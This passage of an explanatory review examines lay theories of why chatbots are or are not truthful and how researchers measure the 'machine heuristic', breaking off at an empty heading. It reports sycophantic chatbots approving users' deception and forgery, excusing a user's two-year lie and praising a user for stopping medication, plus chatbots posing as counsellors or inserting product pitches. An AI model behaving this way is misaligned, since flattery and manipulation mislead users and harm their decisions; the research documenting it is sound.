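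The theory also shapes how people try to protect themselves. Some interviewees told the chatbot to use only "verified" or "evidence-based" references, as one might reasonably ask of a librarian. A chatbot with a search tool may pick better pages as a result, but the instruction doesn't ensure that its answer agrees with them. A chatbot without a search tool may just write in the style of a well-sourced answer.

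### "It calculates, so it is exact"

People may expect a chatbot's answers to be exact because it is a computer program and computers do arithmetic without mistakes. Few would put it so baldly, but the related belief that AI decides by reason rather than feeling is very strong. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), 100 participants rated either a typical person or an AI on a nine-point scale from deciding by feeling (1) to deciding by reason (9). The AI averaged 8.35 and the person 4.33. Because that scale forced a choice between reason and feeling, a further experiment asked 101 people about each separately, and the contrast between AI and person persisted.

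The belief that AI is driven by reason also affected behaviour. Participants played a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often turn down unfair splits even though a small sum is better than none. Those who thought they were playing against an AI made choices closer to what economic theory defines as rational, and the analysis linked this shift to their belief about AI. The paper suggests that the belief may come from emotionless robots in fiction and from the real use of computers for logic.

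None of these experiments measured whether people think AI is accurate. Someone can believe that a machine reasons without emotion and still expect it to reason from bad information. It is plausible that people assume a machine is right because it has no feelings, but these experiments don't show that they do.

A computer's accuracy at arithmetic does not make a chatbot's answers true. The argument that it does confuses calculating an answer with calculating a probability for each possible next word. A chatbot does the second, and although the hardware makes almost no mistakes, it can work out very precisely that a false word is the most likely one. Exact arithmetic guarantees the answer only when the chatbot passes a sum to a calculator or runs a program, and only if it has set up the problem correctly. Leading models are now very good at mathematics, but this comes from their training and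 tools rather than from the computer's ability to add.

### "It has read everything, so it gives the balanced view"

Some people reason that a chatbot has learned from newspapers, officials and experts with different points of view, so their biases should cancel out and leave something close to the truth. CNTI found this reasoning particularly among Indian interviewees, many of whom used chatbots to escape the bias of the mainstream media. One chose Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, to avoid "one-sided opinions" from officials and news channels. Chatbot answers can also sound balanced, and *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) cites an experiment in which participants rated ChatGPT's advice on 50 personal dilemmas from newspaper advice columns as more balanced than the columnists'.

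Combining sources does reduce error, but only so far as their errors are independent. Suppose that many sources estimate the same quantity, that each one's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two sources have a correlation of ρ. The average of n sources then has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

As n grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving only the first. If ρ is 0.3, even averaging unlimited sources leaves a typical error 55 per cent as large as a single source's. A thousand articles that repeat one agency report add little to the report itself. A bias that all the sources share is worse, because averaging doesn't reduce it at all. CNTI points out that the models learned largely from the same media whose bias the interviewees wanted to escape.

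The formula also casts doubt on the most common way CNTI's interviewees checked answers, which was to compare two chatbots. Disagreement is a useful warning that at least one chatbot is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that both are right than it looks, because different companies train their models on much of the same text.

A chatbot's reply is a single draw from the range of possible continuations its model has learned, not an average of what the model has read. Lin lists "the average of the internet" among the common misconceptions about language models. The wording of the question, the settings for choosing words and later training all affect the reply. The bland, even-handed tone of many chatbots is thus their makers' choice rather than a natural result of wide reading. Balance is the wrong aim when one side is mistaken, as in a dispute over whether a vaccine contains a microchip.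 The theory works best on questions of value or policy, where a user who asks for the strongest case on each side benefits from the breadth of the training text.

One American interviewee wanted to know what percentage of an AI's answer came from each source, and whether it might be 70 per cent Fox News. No other interviewee asked how the sources were mixed.

### "It wants nothing, so it has no reason to lie"

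People deceive one another for money, out of pride or from loyalty to a group. Some people think a machine has none of these motives, and so they believe what it says. Two of CNTI's American interviewees reasoned this way, and one said that chatbots "don't have an opinion" and so can't give biased information. A participant in the interviews by Shi and colleagues dismissed the possibility that one reply was biased, calling the reply "objective fact" with "no room for deception or manipulation".

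The philosopher Boyd (2024) partly defends this expectation in *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?*. We usually trust people because we think they mean well, and we can't trust a machine for that reason. But someone who feels surrounded by people trying to mislead them may prefer a source that has no intention to deceive, even if it has no goodwill either. Boyd suggests that this may partly explain why conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories in one experiment, though the experimenters did not settle on a single explanation.

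The defence has real force, because self-interest is a common cause of false testimony. An estate agent earns a commission by overpraising a flat, and a surgeon may play down a mistake to protect a reputation. A source with no personal stake would not do either. A simple calculation shows how much this is worth. If a source deceives on a share d of its claims, and is mistaken on a share m of the others, the share of false claims is

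d + (1 − d) × m.

Lacking a motive to deceive rules out lies but does not reduce mistakes. A salesman who deceives on 10 per cent of his claims and is mistaken on 5 per cent of the rest would say something false 14.5 per cent of the time. An equally well-informed machine that never deceives would do so only 5 per cent of the time. But if the machine were mistaken on 20 per cent of its claims, the listener would be better off with the salesman.

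The argument first fails when it moves from "it isn't lying" to "it is right". The writer in The Scholarly Kitchen who had searched for the nonexistent study wondered, "Did ChatGPT just knowingly lie to me?" A lie requires the speaker to know that the statement is false, so ChatGPT may well not have lied, but the study still didn't exist.

Researchers and philosophers dispute whether a language model has anything like goals, but having none would not guarantee that it tells the truth. What people want can still affect what it says. A shopkeeper can rig a set of scales to give readings that favour the shop, and a chatbot's answers likewise depend on what people rewarded during training. When developers train a model on the replies that people prefer, and people prefer replies that agree with them, the model can become sycophantic, meaning it tends to tell users what they want to hear.

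### What people make of a flattering machine

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, on average. The test included 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal dispute, and the researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. The models still sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. When users described harmful acts, including deception and forgery, the models approved 47 per cent of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may have different rates.

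Shaoshuai Meng, a life scientist at Peking University, objected in a letter to *Science* that comparing the models with people may be unfair to the models, because people flatter one another too. Cheng and colleagues replied that they had compared the models with people who had no stake in the dispute, which is one common expectation of an adviser (both quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). This is the right comparison for the theory that a machine has no reason to lie, because the theory's appeal is that a machine will judge like a disinterested stranger. The models' answers were much kinder than those of disinterested strangers.

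Experiments on users provide stronger evidence. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Each person was randomly assigned a version instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. Those who talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot's competence 8 per cent more and its integrity 9 per cent more.

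Participants often described the approving chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also list the phrases "honest assessment" and "helpful guidance free from bias", and report that participants mentioned objectivity equally often whichever version they had used. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), this suggests that users could not tell when a chatbot was being too agreeable.

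The disapproving version was not neutral either, because it was instructed to find fault. People were randomly assigned to a version, so the conflicts in the two groups should have been similar, and the two verdicts can't both have been right in general. Yet people seem to have called whichever one they got objective. By the test of Jacovi and colleagues, that impression was unwarranted, because it stayed the same when the slant was reversed.

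One reason may be the style of the flattery, since the models rarely told users outright that they were right. In an example from Stanford, a user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The reply began, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire", and went on to describe an interest in the true dynamics of the relationship. That reads like an analysis of the case, though its effect is to excuse the user. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher on the project, says that users know chatbots flatter people, but the team was surprised that users did not realise the flattery was making them more self-centred. Knowing that chatbots flatter people evidently doesn't help users much in spotting flattery in replies about themselves.

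In another experiment, with 801 participants, those who saw their adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by its approval. Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that believing an adviser is objective makes its flattery more harmful. The effect could also run the other way, because people have good reason to call an adviser objective once it has persuaded them. The researchers measured perceived objectivity but did not assign it, so experiments that vary how neutral a source seems would be better able to settle the question.

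### "It is on my side"

Some people trust a chatbot because it seems to care about them. It is patient and kind and takes their side, so they expect it to tell them the truth. The belief that it cares seems inconsistent with the belief that a machine wants nothing, but a person need not hold both at once, and either one makes checking its answers seem unnecessary.

Shi and colleagues gave participants a scenario in which a user says they have stopped taking their medication and the chatbot congratulates them on their courage. One participant found the reply "heart-warming". After reading the alternative, which advised speaking to a doctor, the same person asked, "what if what I'm doing is wrong?" and felt deceived by the first answer. Another participant said she would believe a chatbot's flattering estimate of her intelligence and assume she was in the top one or two per cent.

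The interviews also suggest that people are better at noticing a sales pitch than flattery. Of the 34 participants, 31 called it manipulative when a chatbot slipped product recommendations into advice about sleep, but only 17 said the same of excessive flattery. All 34 were under 30, and they saw a neutral reply beside the manipulative one while an interviewer asked about manipulation. People would probably notice less in everyday use, where they have no second reply for comparison. People who notice manipulation also don't always object to it. One participant thought a chatbot's flattery was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

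This reasoning is weakest where it infers care for the person's interests from a kind manner. A good friend will sometimes tell you that you are wrong and put up with your annoyance. Training on immediate approval rewards replies that please the reader now, regardless of how things turn out in a month. The theory is partly right, since a company wants customers to come back and will lose some if its advice visibly harms them. But that pressure works only when users can trace the harm to the advice. A person who never apologised to a friend may not realise that a chatbot influenced that decision.

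### "Its makers or the law would not let it say false things"

People expect a machine to tell the truth partly because they assume the company selling it has prevented false answers. The company controls its product, and selling false information could damage its reputation and lose it money in court, so they conclude that any answer they see must have passed some sort of check. People reason the same way about medicines and aircraft, mostly with good results.

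There is little direct evidence that people reason like this about chatbots. The closest comes from Shi and colleagues, who asked participants whom they held responsible for manipulative replies. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. One participant said that "the company should be responsible for this kind of design". But people can believe that a company ought to prevent such replies without believing that it has, and these participants had just read one that the company in the scenario had failed to prevent.

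Anyone who does hold the theory is wrong to treat a chatbot like a product that inspectors test before it leaves the factory, because each reply is new and nobody at the company reads it before the user does. Filters can block dangerous categories, such as instructions for making weapons, but they can't separate a false treaty date from a true one. Further training makes errors rarer overall but doesn't check individual replies. The law mostly acts afterwards, as in the Air Canada case, by making a company pay for a falsehood that a customer has already relied on.

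The theory does support a weaker conclusion, that users have reason for some confidence in the product's general standard. Companies have reason to work hardest on the errors that would harm them most, so a user might expect more care over questions about suicide than over the plots of minor novels. A record of independent tests could show whether that confidence is justified.

### "It speaks for its company"

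The main distrustful theory also starts from the company's control over what the chatbot learns and how it behaves, but concludes that the answers will serve the company because it wants profit. In 1,018 Reddit comments about AI ethics, posted between July 2023 and June 2025, researchers found two versions of this idea: that AI corporations manipulate truth and emotions, and that they put profit before ethical principles. People who comment on AI ethics online are hardly typical of the public, but ordinary users have expressed milder forms of the idea in interviews. One of CNTI's interviewees called chatbots a "black box" that might covertly promote products. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a chatbot that helps people decide how to vote, an interviewee wanted to know the vested interests of the people behind it before trusting the chatbot.

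Advertising has made the theory more concrete. ChatGPT has carried adverts since February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October they were available in 89 countries, over 100,000 advertisers had used them, and more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the adverts were earning $3 billion a year, at an annualized rate, after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November. That is about $2.50 a year for each weekly user, though the rate followed a seasonal peak. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) calls advertising one pillar of the company's business, alongside subscriptions and sales to firms and developers, and says that it helps pay for the free version.

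Advertisers do not write ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI selects adverts in a system separate from the one that generates replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). A language model does read the conversation to choose the adverts. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes it as interpreting what the user wants over several turns, after which the system runs an auction for the space. EconoTimes reports that the systems are separate so that a fault in the advertising service can't delay a reply. The separation also closes the most obvious route by which an advertiser could change an answer.

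A company could also earn more from flattering answers without any advertiser influencing them, because income from both adverts and subscriptions grows when people use a chatbot more. Cheng and colleagues found that people were 13 per cent more inclined to return to the approving chatbot, and they argue that developers therefore have little incentive to reduce sycophancy. Experiments on users can't show whether any company has kept a model sycophantic for this reason. Some customers create the opposite pressure, since firms that pay for a model to do their accounts care more about correct figures than flattery.

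People who distrust a machine because of who made it are right that the company's interests can affect its answers, even if the machine has no interests of its own. But they are wrong to doubt every answer for that reason, including those in which the company has no stake. If the company sells advertising, it may also have a stake in answers about what to buy.

### "It has a political slant"

People with political views wrote the training text and rated the replies, so the model will have absorbed their leanings and its answers can't be trusted. Shi and colleagues tested reactions to a reply that distorted election deadlines. One participant said it seemed meant to "make me feel bad about one political party", and added that a supporter of the other side would "be happy and believe it and tell people". Another, discussing a different scenario, thought that "the model itself might have bias",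 attributing the problem to the machine rather than to anyone's plan.

Training text and raters do have leanings, and a company has to decide how its chatbot should handle topics like abortion and immigration, where no choice will seem neutral to everyone. But it doesn't follow that the chatbot's answers are false. A slant in what it emphasizes about immigration policy is little evidence of whether it can name the members of the cabinet.

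People also can't easily sense a chatbot's slant. CNTI found that interviewees tended to verify an answer when it contradicted what they already thought or when the stakes were high. Readers who check only unwelcome answers will find errors only in those, and may conclude that the chatbot leans against their views. A slant toward their own views feels like accuracy, as the participant who imagined the pleased supporter had realised. Sycophancy could make this worse, because a chatbot that echoes its user may seem fair to people with opposite views. An interviewee in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* suggested a better method, an audit by independent third parties. Auditors can ask the same questions from both sides and compare the replies, which a single user rarely does.

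### "It doesn't care whether it is true"

The most sophisticated distrustful theory comes from philosophy. Hicks and colleagues argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's falsehoods are "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, rather than lies or hallucinations. A bullshitter says whatever suits the purpose without caring whether it is true, whereas a liar keeps track of the truth in order to lead others away from it. On this view, a chatbot's purpose is to produce text that reads as if a person had written it, whether or not the text is true. Bertina and Shakeri similarly say that training aims at "matching the data", not truth.

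The theory of the motiveless machine leaves out indifference to the truth. A source with no reason to lie may have no reason to tell the truth either, so its lack of motive is no reassurance. Indifference also explains why a chatbot's true and false sentences sound alike, because the same process produces both without necessarily marking the difference.

Lin counts "bullshit generators", like "stochastic parrots", among the slogans that people have stretched into folk theories. The term goes too far as a general description of chatbots, because something can be indifferent to the truth and still track it. A thermometer doesn't care about the temperature, but it is reliable because its makers built it so that the reading depends on the heat. Developers can do something similar with a language model, for example by training it on math and programming problems where a computer can check the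 answer, and rewarding only correct work. This can make the model's answers depend more closely on the truth even if the model doesn't come to care about it.

Unlike a thermometer's readings, a chatbot's answers match the truth more or less closely depending on the subject. Boyd observes that people stop questioning an alarm clock because it is predictable and does only what they set it to do. They ask a chatbot for things they don't already know, so they can't predict what it will say. A clock that has worked for a year will probably work tomorrow, but a chatbot's year of correct answers about Python code is much weaker evidence of how well it will answer questions about tenancy law.

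## What is the machine heuristic and how is it measured?

People may judge a chatbot by a shortcut, expecting from it what they expect from machines in general, even when the reasons they give interviewers are about databases or motives. Communication researchers call this shortcut the machine heuristic. Its positive form is the belief that machines are accurate and unbiased, and its negative form is the belief that they are rigid and lack judgement. The idea dates from 2008, when it concerned computers that picked news stories. Researchers have since used the term for several different beliefs, and it is hard to show that anyone used the shortcut in a particular case.

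### From a cue to a judgement

*The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) begins with how hard it is to tell who is speaking online. A news agency's claim might appear on a newspaper's website, be posted to a discussion group, and then reach you in a friend's email. Most readers won't assess every source in that chain, so they judge the claim by cues that are easy to see. MAIN stands for four features of digital media that supply these cues: modality (text, sound or video), agency (who or what appears to be the source), interactivity and navigability. The machine heuristic comes under agency and works in four steps.

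1. The technology gives the reader a cue. For example, a page indicates that a computer chose the news stories on it.
2. The cue calls up a rule from memory. Here the rule is that if a machine chose the story, "it must be objective in its selection" and free from ideological bias.
3. The reader applies the rule to the story and rates its quality more highly.
4. The reader finds the story more credible as a result.

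The process depends on three conditions. The reader must notice the cue, the rule must be accessible (it comes to mind easily, usually because the person applies it often), and the rule must be relevant to the judgement. Readers often fail to notice the cue. *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* (Waddell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 820 Americans saw a news article under either a reporter's name or "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter". Among participants given no advance notice of the author, at most 53 per cent could say afterwards whether it was a human or an algorithm, compared with about 98 per cent of those told before the article.

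The second condition explains why the effect should vary from person to person. If two readers notice the same byline but only one habitually thinks of computers as impartial, only that reader has a rule to apply. Suppose an algorithm's byline adds 0.6 points to an article's credibility among the third of readers to whom the rule readily comes to mind, and nothing among the rest. The average effect is then 0.2 points, which a small experiment could easily miss.

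Sundar notes that people can apply a heuristic deliberately while studying a message closely. More often they don't realise that they are using one, and if asked why they accepted a message, they say only that it seemed credible. Researchers therefore can't find out just by asking whether someone used the machine heuristic.

The original evidence for the heuristic was thin. In an earlier experiment by Sundar and Clifford Nass, participants read identical news stories and were told that news editors, a computer, other users or they themselves had selected them. They rated the stories as higher in quality when they thought a computer had chosen them than when they thought editors had. Sundar offered the machine heuristic as the probable reason after the fact. According to Waddell, attributing the selection to a computer rather than editors did not similarly raise the stories' credibility, which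 is the judgement the theory was meant to explain. Participants liked the stories best when they thought other users had chosen them, which can't be due to a belief about machines.

### The airline booking experiment

Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, tested the prediction about accessibility more directly. They recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid online jobs. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, each participant used either a human or a machine chat agent to find and buy a plane ticket. After returning the flight information, the agent asked for their credit card details, and participants reported whether they intended to give them. Their responses to five statements about interacting with machines measured how strongly they believed that machines are more secure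 and trustworthy than humans.

Participants were more willing to give their card details to the machine agent than to the human one. This preference was much stronger among people who held the belief strongly, and Penn State reports that people who did not hold it treated the two agents alike. Strong and weak believers did not differ in their willingness to give the details to the human agent.

In this last result, the belief made a difference only when the agent was a machine, as the theory predicts. A trusting nature or carelessness with cards therefore can't be the whole explanation. People with those traits might also agree with flattering statements about machines, but they would have been more willing to give their details to either agent.

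The experiment does not rule out other explanations. Sundar and Kim randomly assigned the agent but not the belief, and people who think well of machines may differ from others in other ways, such as having shopped online for years without trouble. The five statements also measured how strongly people agreed with the rule, which may not match how quickly it comes to mind. Finally, participants reported only an intention to share their card number, which is less risky than sharing it.

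The belief in this experiment was also about the safety of personal information rather than truth. Sundar suggests that people trust machines with their details because machines don't gossip or intend to misuse the details illegally, and he warns that criminals could exploit this trust by posing as automated services. Trusting a machine to keep a card number safe is different from trusting it to be right, since a machine can protect the number and still give the wrong departure time.

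### Measuring the belief

Many experiments on the machine heuristic never measured it. Waddell points out that most researchers compared articles with human and machine bylines and assumed that the heuristic caused any difference. Some used ratings of bias as a stand-in, which is circular. The heuristic is supposed to explain why readers see less bias in a machine's work, so a low bias rating can't also be the proof that they used it.

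The alternative is to ask people whether they agree with the rule. Researchers usually write several statements and check that people answer them consistently, using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. For k statements with similar spreads of answers and an average correlation of r between them, alpha is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Cronbach's alpha approaches 1 as people's answers to a set of statements become more strongly correlated. In a study of video recommendations, *Are you aware of what you are watching?* (2022) measured the machine heuristic with three statements, which said that machines are more objective than humans, that they make better ethical decisions, and that their decisions don't harm others. Alpha was 0.56, which implies an average correlation of only about 0.3. This low correlation is unsurprising, because someone can think a machine is objective without wanting it to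 settle an ethical question. A score that adds up these answers therefore mixes at least two beliefs.

A high alpha can also be a problem. Waddell used two statements, that a story by an algorithm "must be objective" and that it "must be free of bias". The answers correlated at .86, but the statements mean nearly the same thing. Average agreement was 2.89 on a seven-point scale, below the midpoint of 4. This could mean that few people still hold the rule, as Waddell suggests. The word "must" may also have lowered agreement, since a reader who thinks algorithms are usually less biased than reporters would have to disagree.

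*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) measured the machine heuristic with seven statements adapted from earlier research, in a study where people debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Cronbach's alpha was 0.97, which implies an average correlation of about 0.82 between the statements. The seven included "AI is better than humans at discussing my beliefs" and "I trust AI more than humans when discussing my beliefs". The second statement measures trust itself, so if a researcher finds that the heuristic predicts trust, part of the result comes from measuring trust twice.

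Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, developed a general scale in three studies with a combined 1,129 participants.

- **Open survey (270 people).** Participants answered open-ended questions in their own words. Yang and Sundar drew the statements for the scale from these answers and from a formal definition of the concept.
- **Exploratory factor analysis (448 people).** New participants rated the statements. Exploratory factor analysis looks for groups of statements that people answer in similar ways, which suggests that each group reflects a single underlying belief. The researcher doesn't decide the groups in advance.
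- **Confirmatory factor analysis (411 people).** The researchers then fixed the grouping and tested whether it also fitted the answers of a third sample. They needed new participants because a grouping chosen to fit one set of answers will partly fit its accidents too.

The result was seven statements that measure how strongly a person holds the heuristic, and six sets of words that describe machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

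The scale's seven statements are reflective indicators, which means that the underlying belief is supposed to cause the answers. A person who holds it strongly should agree with all seven, so the answers should correlate, and dropping one statement would do little harm. The six sets of descriptions are formative indicators, which together make up the thing being measured. A common example is a measure of how stressful someone's year has been, based on events such as divorce, bereavement and losing a job. These events add to stress, but they needn't occur together. Because formative indicators needn't correlate, a low alpha isn't a fault, but leaving one out changes what the score means.

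On this account, people's idea of a machine has several independent parts, so two people can get the same score even if one thinks of machines mainly as efficient and the other mainly as fair. The difference matters for truthfulness because believing that machines are fair might be a reason to expect honesty from them, but believing that they are efficient is not. Two of the six sets, rigid and superfluous, are unfavourable, even though the scale is based on the assumption that machines perform better.

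The scale gives researchers a common measure, but the studies that use the term "machine heuristic" have asked about quite different things.

| Source | The belief | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Sundar | A machine's choice is objective and free from ideological bias | Selects news |
| Sundar and Kim | Machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans | Handles card details |
| *Are you aware of what you are watching?* | Machines are more objective, decide better on ethics and do no damage | Recommends videos |
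| Yang and Sundar | Machines perform better than humans | Tasks in general |
| Waddell | An algorithm's story is objective and free of bias | Writes news |
| Ballot and colleagues | AI is better than humans at discussing a person's beliefs | Debates a conspiracy theory |

A finding about one of these beliefs may not hold for another. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, an experiment on political news, found that people trusted human journalists more than AI ones but saw the AI ones as less biased. Whether these readers appeared to favor human or AI journalists would therefore have depended on whether a scale measured trust or objectivity.

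### The negative heuristic and AI fact-checkers

People who notice that a source is a machine may also think less of it. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, a study of how users respond to automated content moderation, defines the positive machine heuristic as the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, and the negative machine heuristic as the belief that machines can't make nuanced, subjective judgements.

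Both heuristics can follow from the same idea of what a machine is. *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* contrasts the impersonal rule-following that people associate with machines with the human ability to share someone's emotions and understand their circumstances. Applying a rule impersonally treats everyone the same, but it can also be inflexible and heartless. A person can therefore hold both heuristics at once and use whichever suits the task. This may be one reason trust in chatbots fell so sharply on personal relationships in Enock and Margetts's survey. It also means that researchers need to measure the two separately, because a single scale from "bad" to "good" would give the same score to someone who holds both strongly and someone who holds neither.

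Fact-checking is a good test because it seems to need both precision and judgement. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 291 US adults a fact-checker that was either human or AI. The fact-checker judged a story by looking for evidence, by looking for features typical of fake news, or by an undisclosed method. Trust in the fact-checker was related to how strongly it triggered both the positive and the negative heuristic.

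Participants understood the evidence-based method better than the feature-based one, but it was more likely to trigger the negative heuristic. Looking for suspicious features sounds mechanical, while deciding what a piece of evidence shows sounds like work for a person. Explaining clearly what an AI does can therefore draw attention to a task that people think machines do badly. Because this reaction depends on what people believe machines are good at, an AI fact-checker could become far more accurate at weighing evidence and still seem unsuited to the job.

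The results of *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI* (Zhang, Fang and Pan, 2026) are harder to interpret. The researchers gave 480 participants fact-checks attributed to a human, an AI, or both working together. Both fact-checks involving AI evoked a stronger machine heuristic than the human one. But participants thought the AI's fact-check was lower in quality and viewed it more negatively, while human–AI collaboration raised perceived quality.

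The machine heuristic may have improved people's view of the AI, but too little to outweigh something else, such as doubts about whether an AI can understand a social dispute. The success of the mixed team fits this explanation, since a human partner could supply the judgement that people think a machine lacks. However, the study also found, unexpectedly, that the heuristic was stronger for social topics, where people might be expected to doubt a machine's judgement most. The heuristic's influence on perceived quality also varied with algorithm appreciation, a person's general preference for algorithms. Noticing that a source is machine-like may therefore make it seem better only to people who like algorithms.

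### Mediator or moderator?

Researchers treat the machine heuristic as a mediator or a moderator in their statistics. A mediator is a step between a cause and its effect. In this role, a machine byline activates the heuristic, which raises credibility. A moderator changes the size of an effect, so a machine byline raises credibility more among people who already hold the heuristic. The MAIN model implies both roles, because a cue activates the heuristic and some people have it more readily available. Researchers often use the same kind of questionnaire for both, even though activation is momentary and holding the heuristic is a fairly lasting trait.

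Waddell tested whether agreement with the machine heuristic mediated the byline's effect on credibility. People who saw the algorithm's byline agreed with the heuristic 0.20 points more than those who saw the human's, and each additional point of agreement went with 0.10 points more credibility. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.02 points on a seven-point scale, which was not statistically significant. A second indirect effect, through perceived bias, added about 0.04 points. The byline otherwise lowered credibility by 0.27 points, more than ten times the estimated increase through the heuristic. The three effects sum to −0.21, close to the actual difference of −0.20 between the two groups.

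This is good evidence that agreement with the rule did not explain how these readers responded to the byline, but weaker evidence that nobody used the rule. One byline is unlikely to strengthen someone's long-held belief that algorithms are objective, even if it reminds them of the belief and they rely on it. Waddell acknowledges that agreeing with a heuristic is not the same as using it, but doubts that people could recall using one, since the process is automatic. Comparing the byline's effect on strong and weak believers, as Sundar and Kim did with their two agents, would better test the influence of a lasting belief.

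Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Normalizing AI*. They showed 233 people a short factual tweet, accurate or inaccurate, from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who endorsed the machine heuristic more strongly rated the source as more credible and objective, and the information as more accurate. In the full sample, though, ratings did not differ significantly between the human and AI sources. A difference appeared only among people who strongly endorsed the heuristic, in an analysis the researchers ran after the main one.

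The later analysis fits the airline experiment, but it needs repeating, because researchers are more likely to find a difference by chance when they regroup participants after the fact. The main result is harder to reconcile with the theory. Jung and colleagues conclude that the heuristic increasingly works whether the source is human or machine, and they call this fading of the source's influence the "evanishing effect". A simpler reading is that the questionnaire partly measured how generously people rate things. Someone who rates machines highly may also rate tweets highly, whoever wrote them.

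### Is it a cause or a summary?

A person's agreement that machines are objective could cause them to trust a particular machine. It could also reflect how they already feel about machines, or about the conversation they have just had. These possibilities are hard to separate in the study by Ballot and colleagues, which measured belief in the heuristic after participants had finished a debate. Among participants who knew they were debating an AI, those who agreed more strongly with the heuristic statements also saw their partner as more neutral (a correlation of .51) and changed their minds more (.33). The researchers note that weak belief in the heuristic may have made people harder to persuade, or that people may have rated AI lower because it had just argued against something they cared about.

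The correlation of .51 means that people who think highly of AI also tend to see it as neutral, but it doesn't show that telling people they are talking to an AI makes the conversation seem neutral. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI rated their partner as less neutral, on average, than those who thought they were talking to a human, even though an AI wrote the replies to both groups.

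To test whether the belief causes people's reactions to a machine or only summarizes them, researchers could measure the belief in an apparently unrelated survey and, a few weeks later, randomly assign people to a human or machine source. They could also test whether the source activates the heuristic by measuring how quickly people respond to statements about machines just after seeing the source, since people usually answer faster when an idea is already in mind. An experiment that strengthened or weakened the belief, for instance by having people read about a case of human or machine bias, would provide even better evidence.

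### Does a rule about machines apply to chatbots?

Sundar expected a human-like appearance to weaken the machine heuristic and trigger a different shortcut, the social presence heuristic, by which people respond to a computer as they would to a social being. Which heuristic helps credibility more should depend on the content. The machine heuristic is an advantage for choosing news objectively, while social presence may help with emotional matters. Sundar's example was Ramona, an online chatbot of the time that was very successful at getting strangers to trust and confide in it.

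Today's chatbots give both kinds of cue. They have a company's logo and a text box, and often describe themselves as AI, but they also write in the first person and respond to the user's mood. If people switch between the two rules, the same chatbot could seem like an impartial machine when they ask about tax and an understanding friend when they ask about a divorce. They would then trust both answers more, even though neither would be more accurate. People might instead apply the negative rule to the divorce question and dismiss the advice.

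Observational research offers some evidence that people still apply the positive rule. In *When the source is a bot*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026) watched 30 adults look into science-related dilemmas in the summer of 2023, using both Google and Bing-Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that cited its sources. Many assumed that the chatbot was inherently correct, which the researchers classed as use of the machine heuristic. But the researchers were interpreting what participants did and said, and the same assumption could come from a folk theory, such as the belief that the chatbot looks up stored facts. A search engine is also a machine, so a rule about all machines doesn't explain why people would assume this of the chatbot in particular. Perhaps the chatbot seemed to be the author of its answer, whereas Google led to pages that other people had written.

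Experience may also replace the general rule with more specific ones. In the University of Kansas' *Study prompts new theory of human-machine communication*, a researcher explains that people who use a machine repeatedly form beliefs about what it does well and badly. People in that research often preferred to ask a human co-worker when expertise mattered, but they preferred a machine for simple or embarrassing questions. Ballot and colleagues ask whether people have developed heuristics specific to language models, and call for surveys that follow people's perceptions over several years. A scale that measures beliefs about "machines" in general would miss much of what a regular user has learned, such as that a particular chatbot writes good code but gets the names of minor court cases wrong.

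## If machines seem objective, why do AI labels often lower credibility?

The machine heuristic predicts that people will find a news story more credible if they think a machine wrote it. Most experiments find no such increase, and on average they find a small decrease.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of algorithm appreciation, is an unwillingness to accept an algorithm's advice or decisions. The classic evidence for it comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. Logg and colleagues (2019) point out that the paper tested whether people would choose an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, although others cite it as evidence about algorithms in general. Someone reading an article with an AI byline usually hasn't seen that AI make mistakes, so any loss of credibility must come from what the reader already believes or prefers.

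### How large is the penalty?

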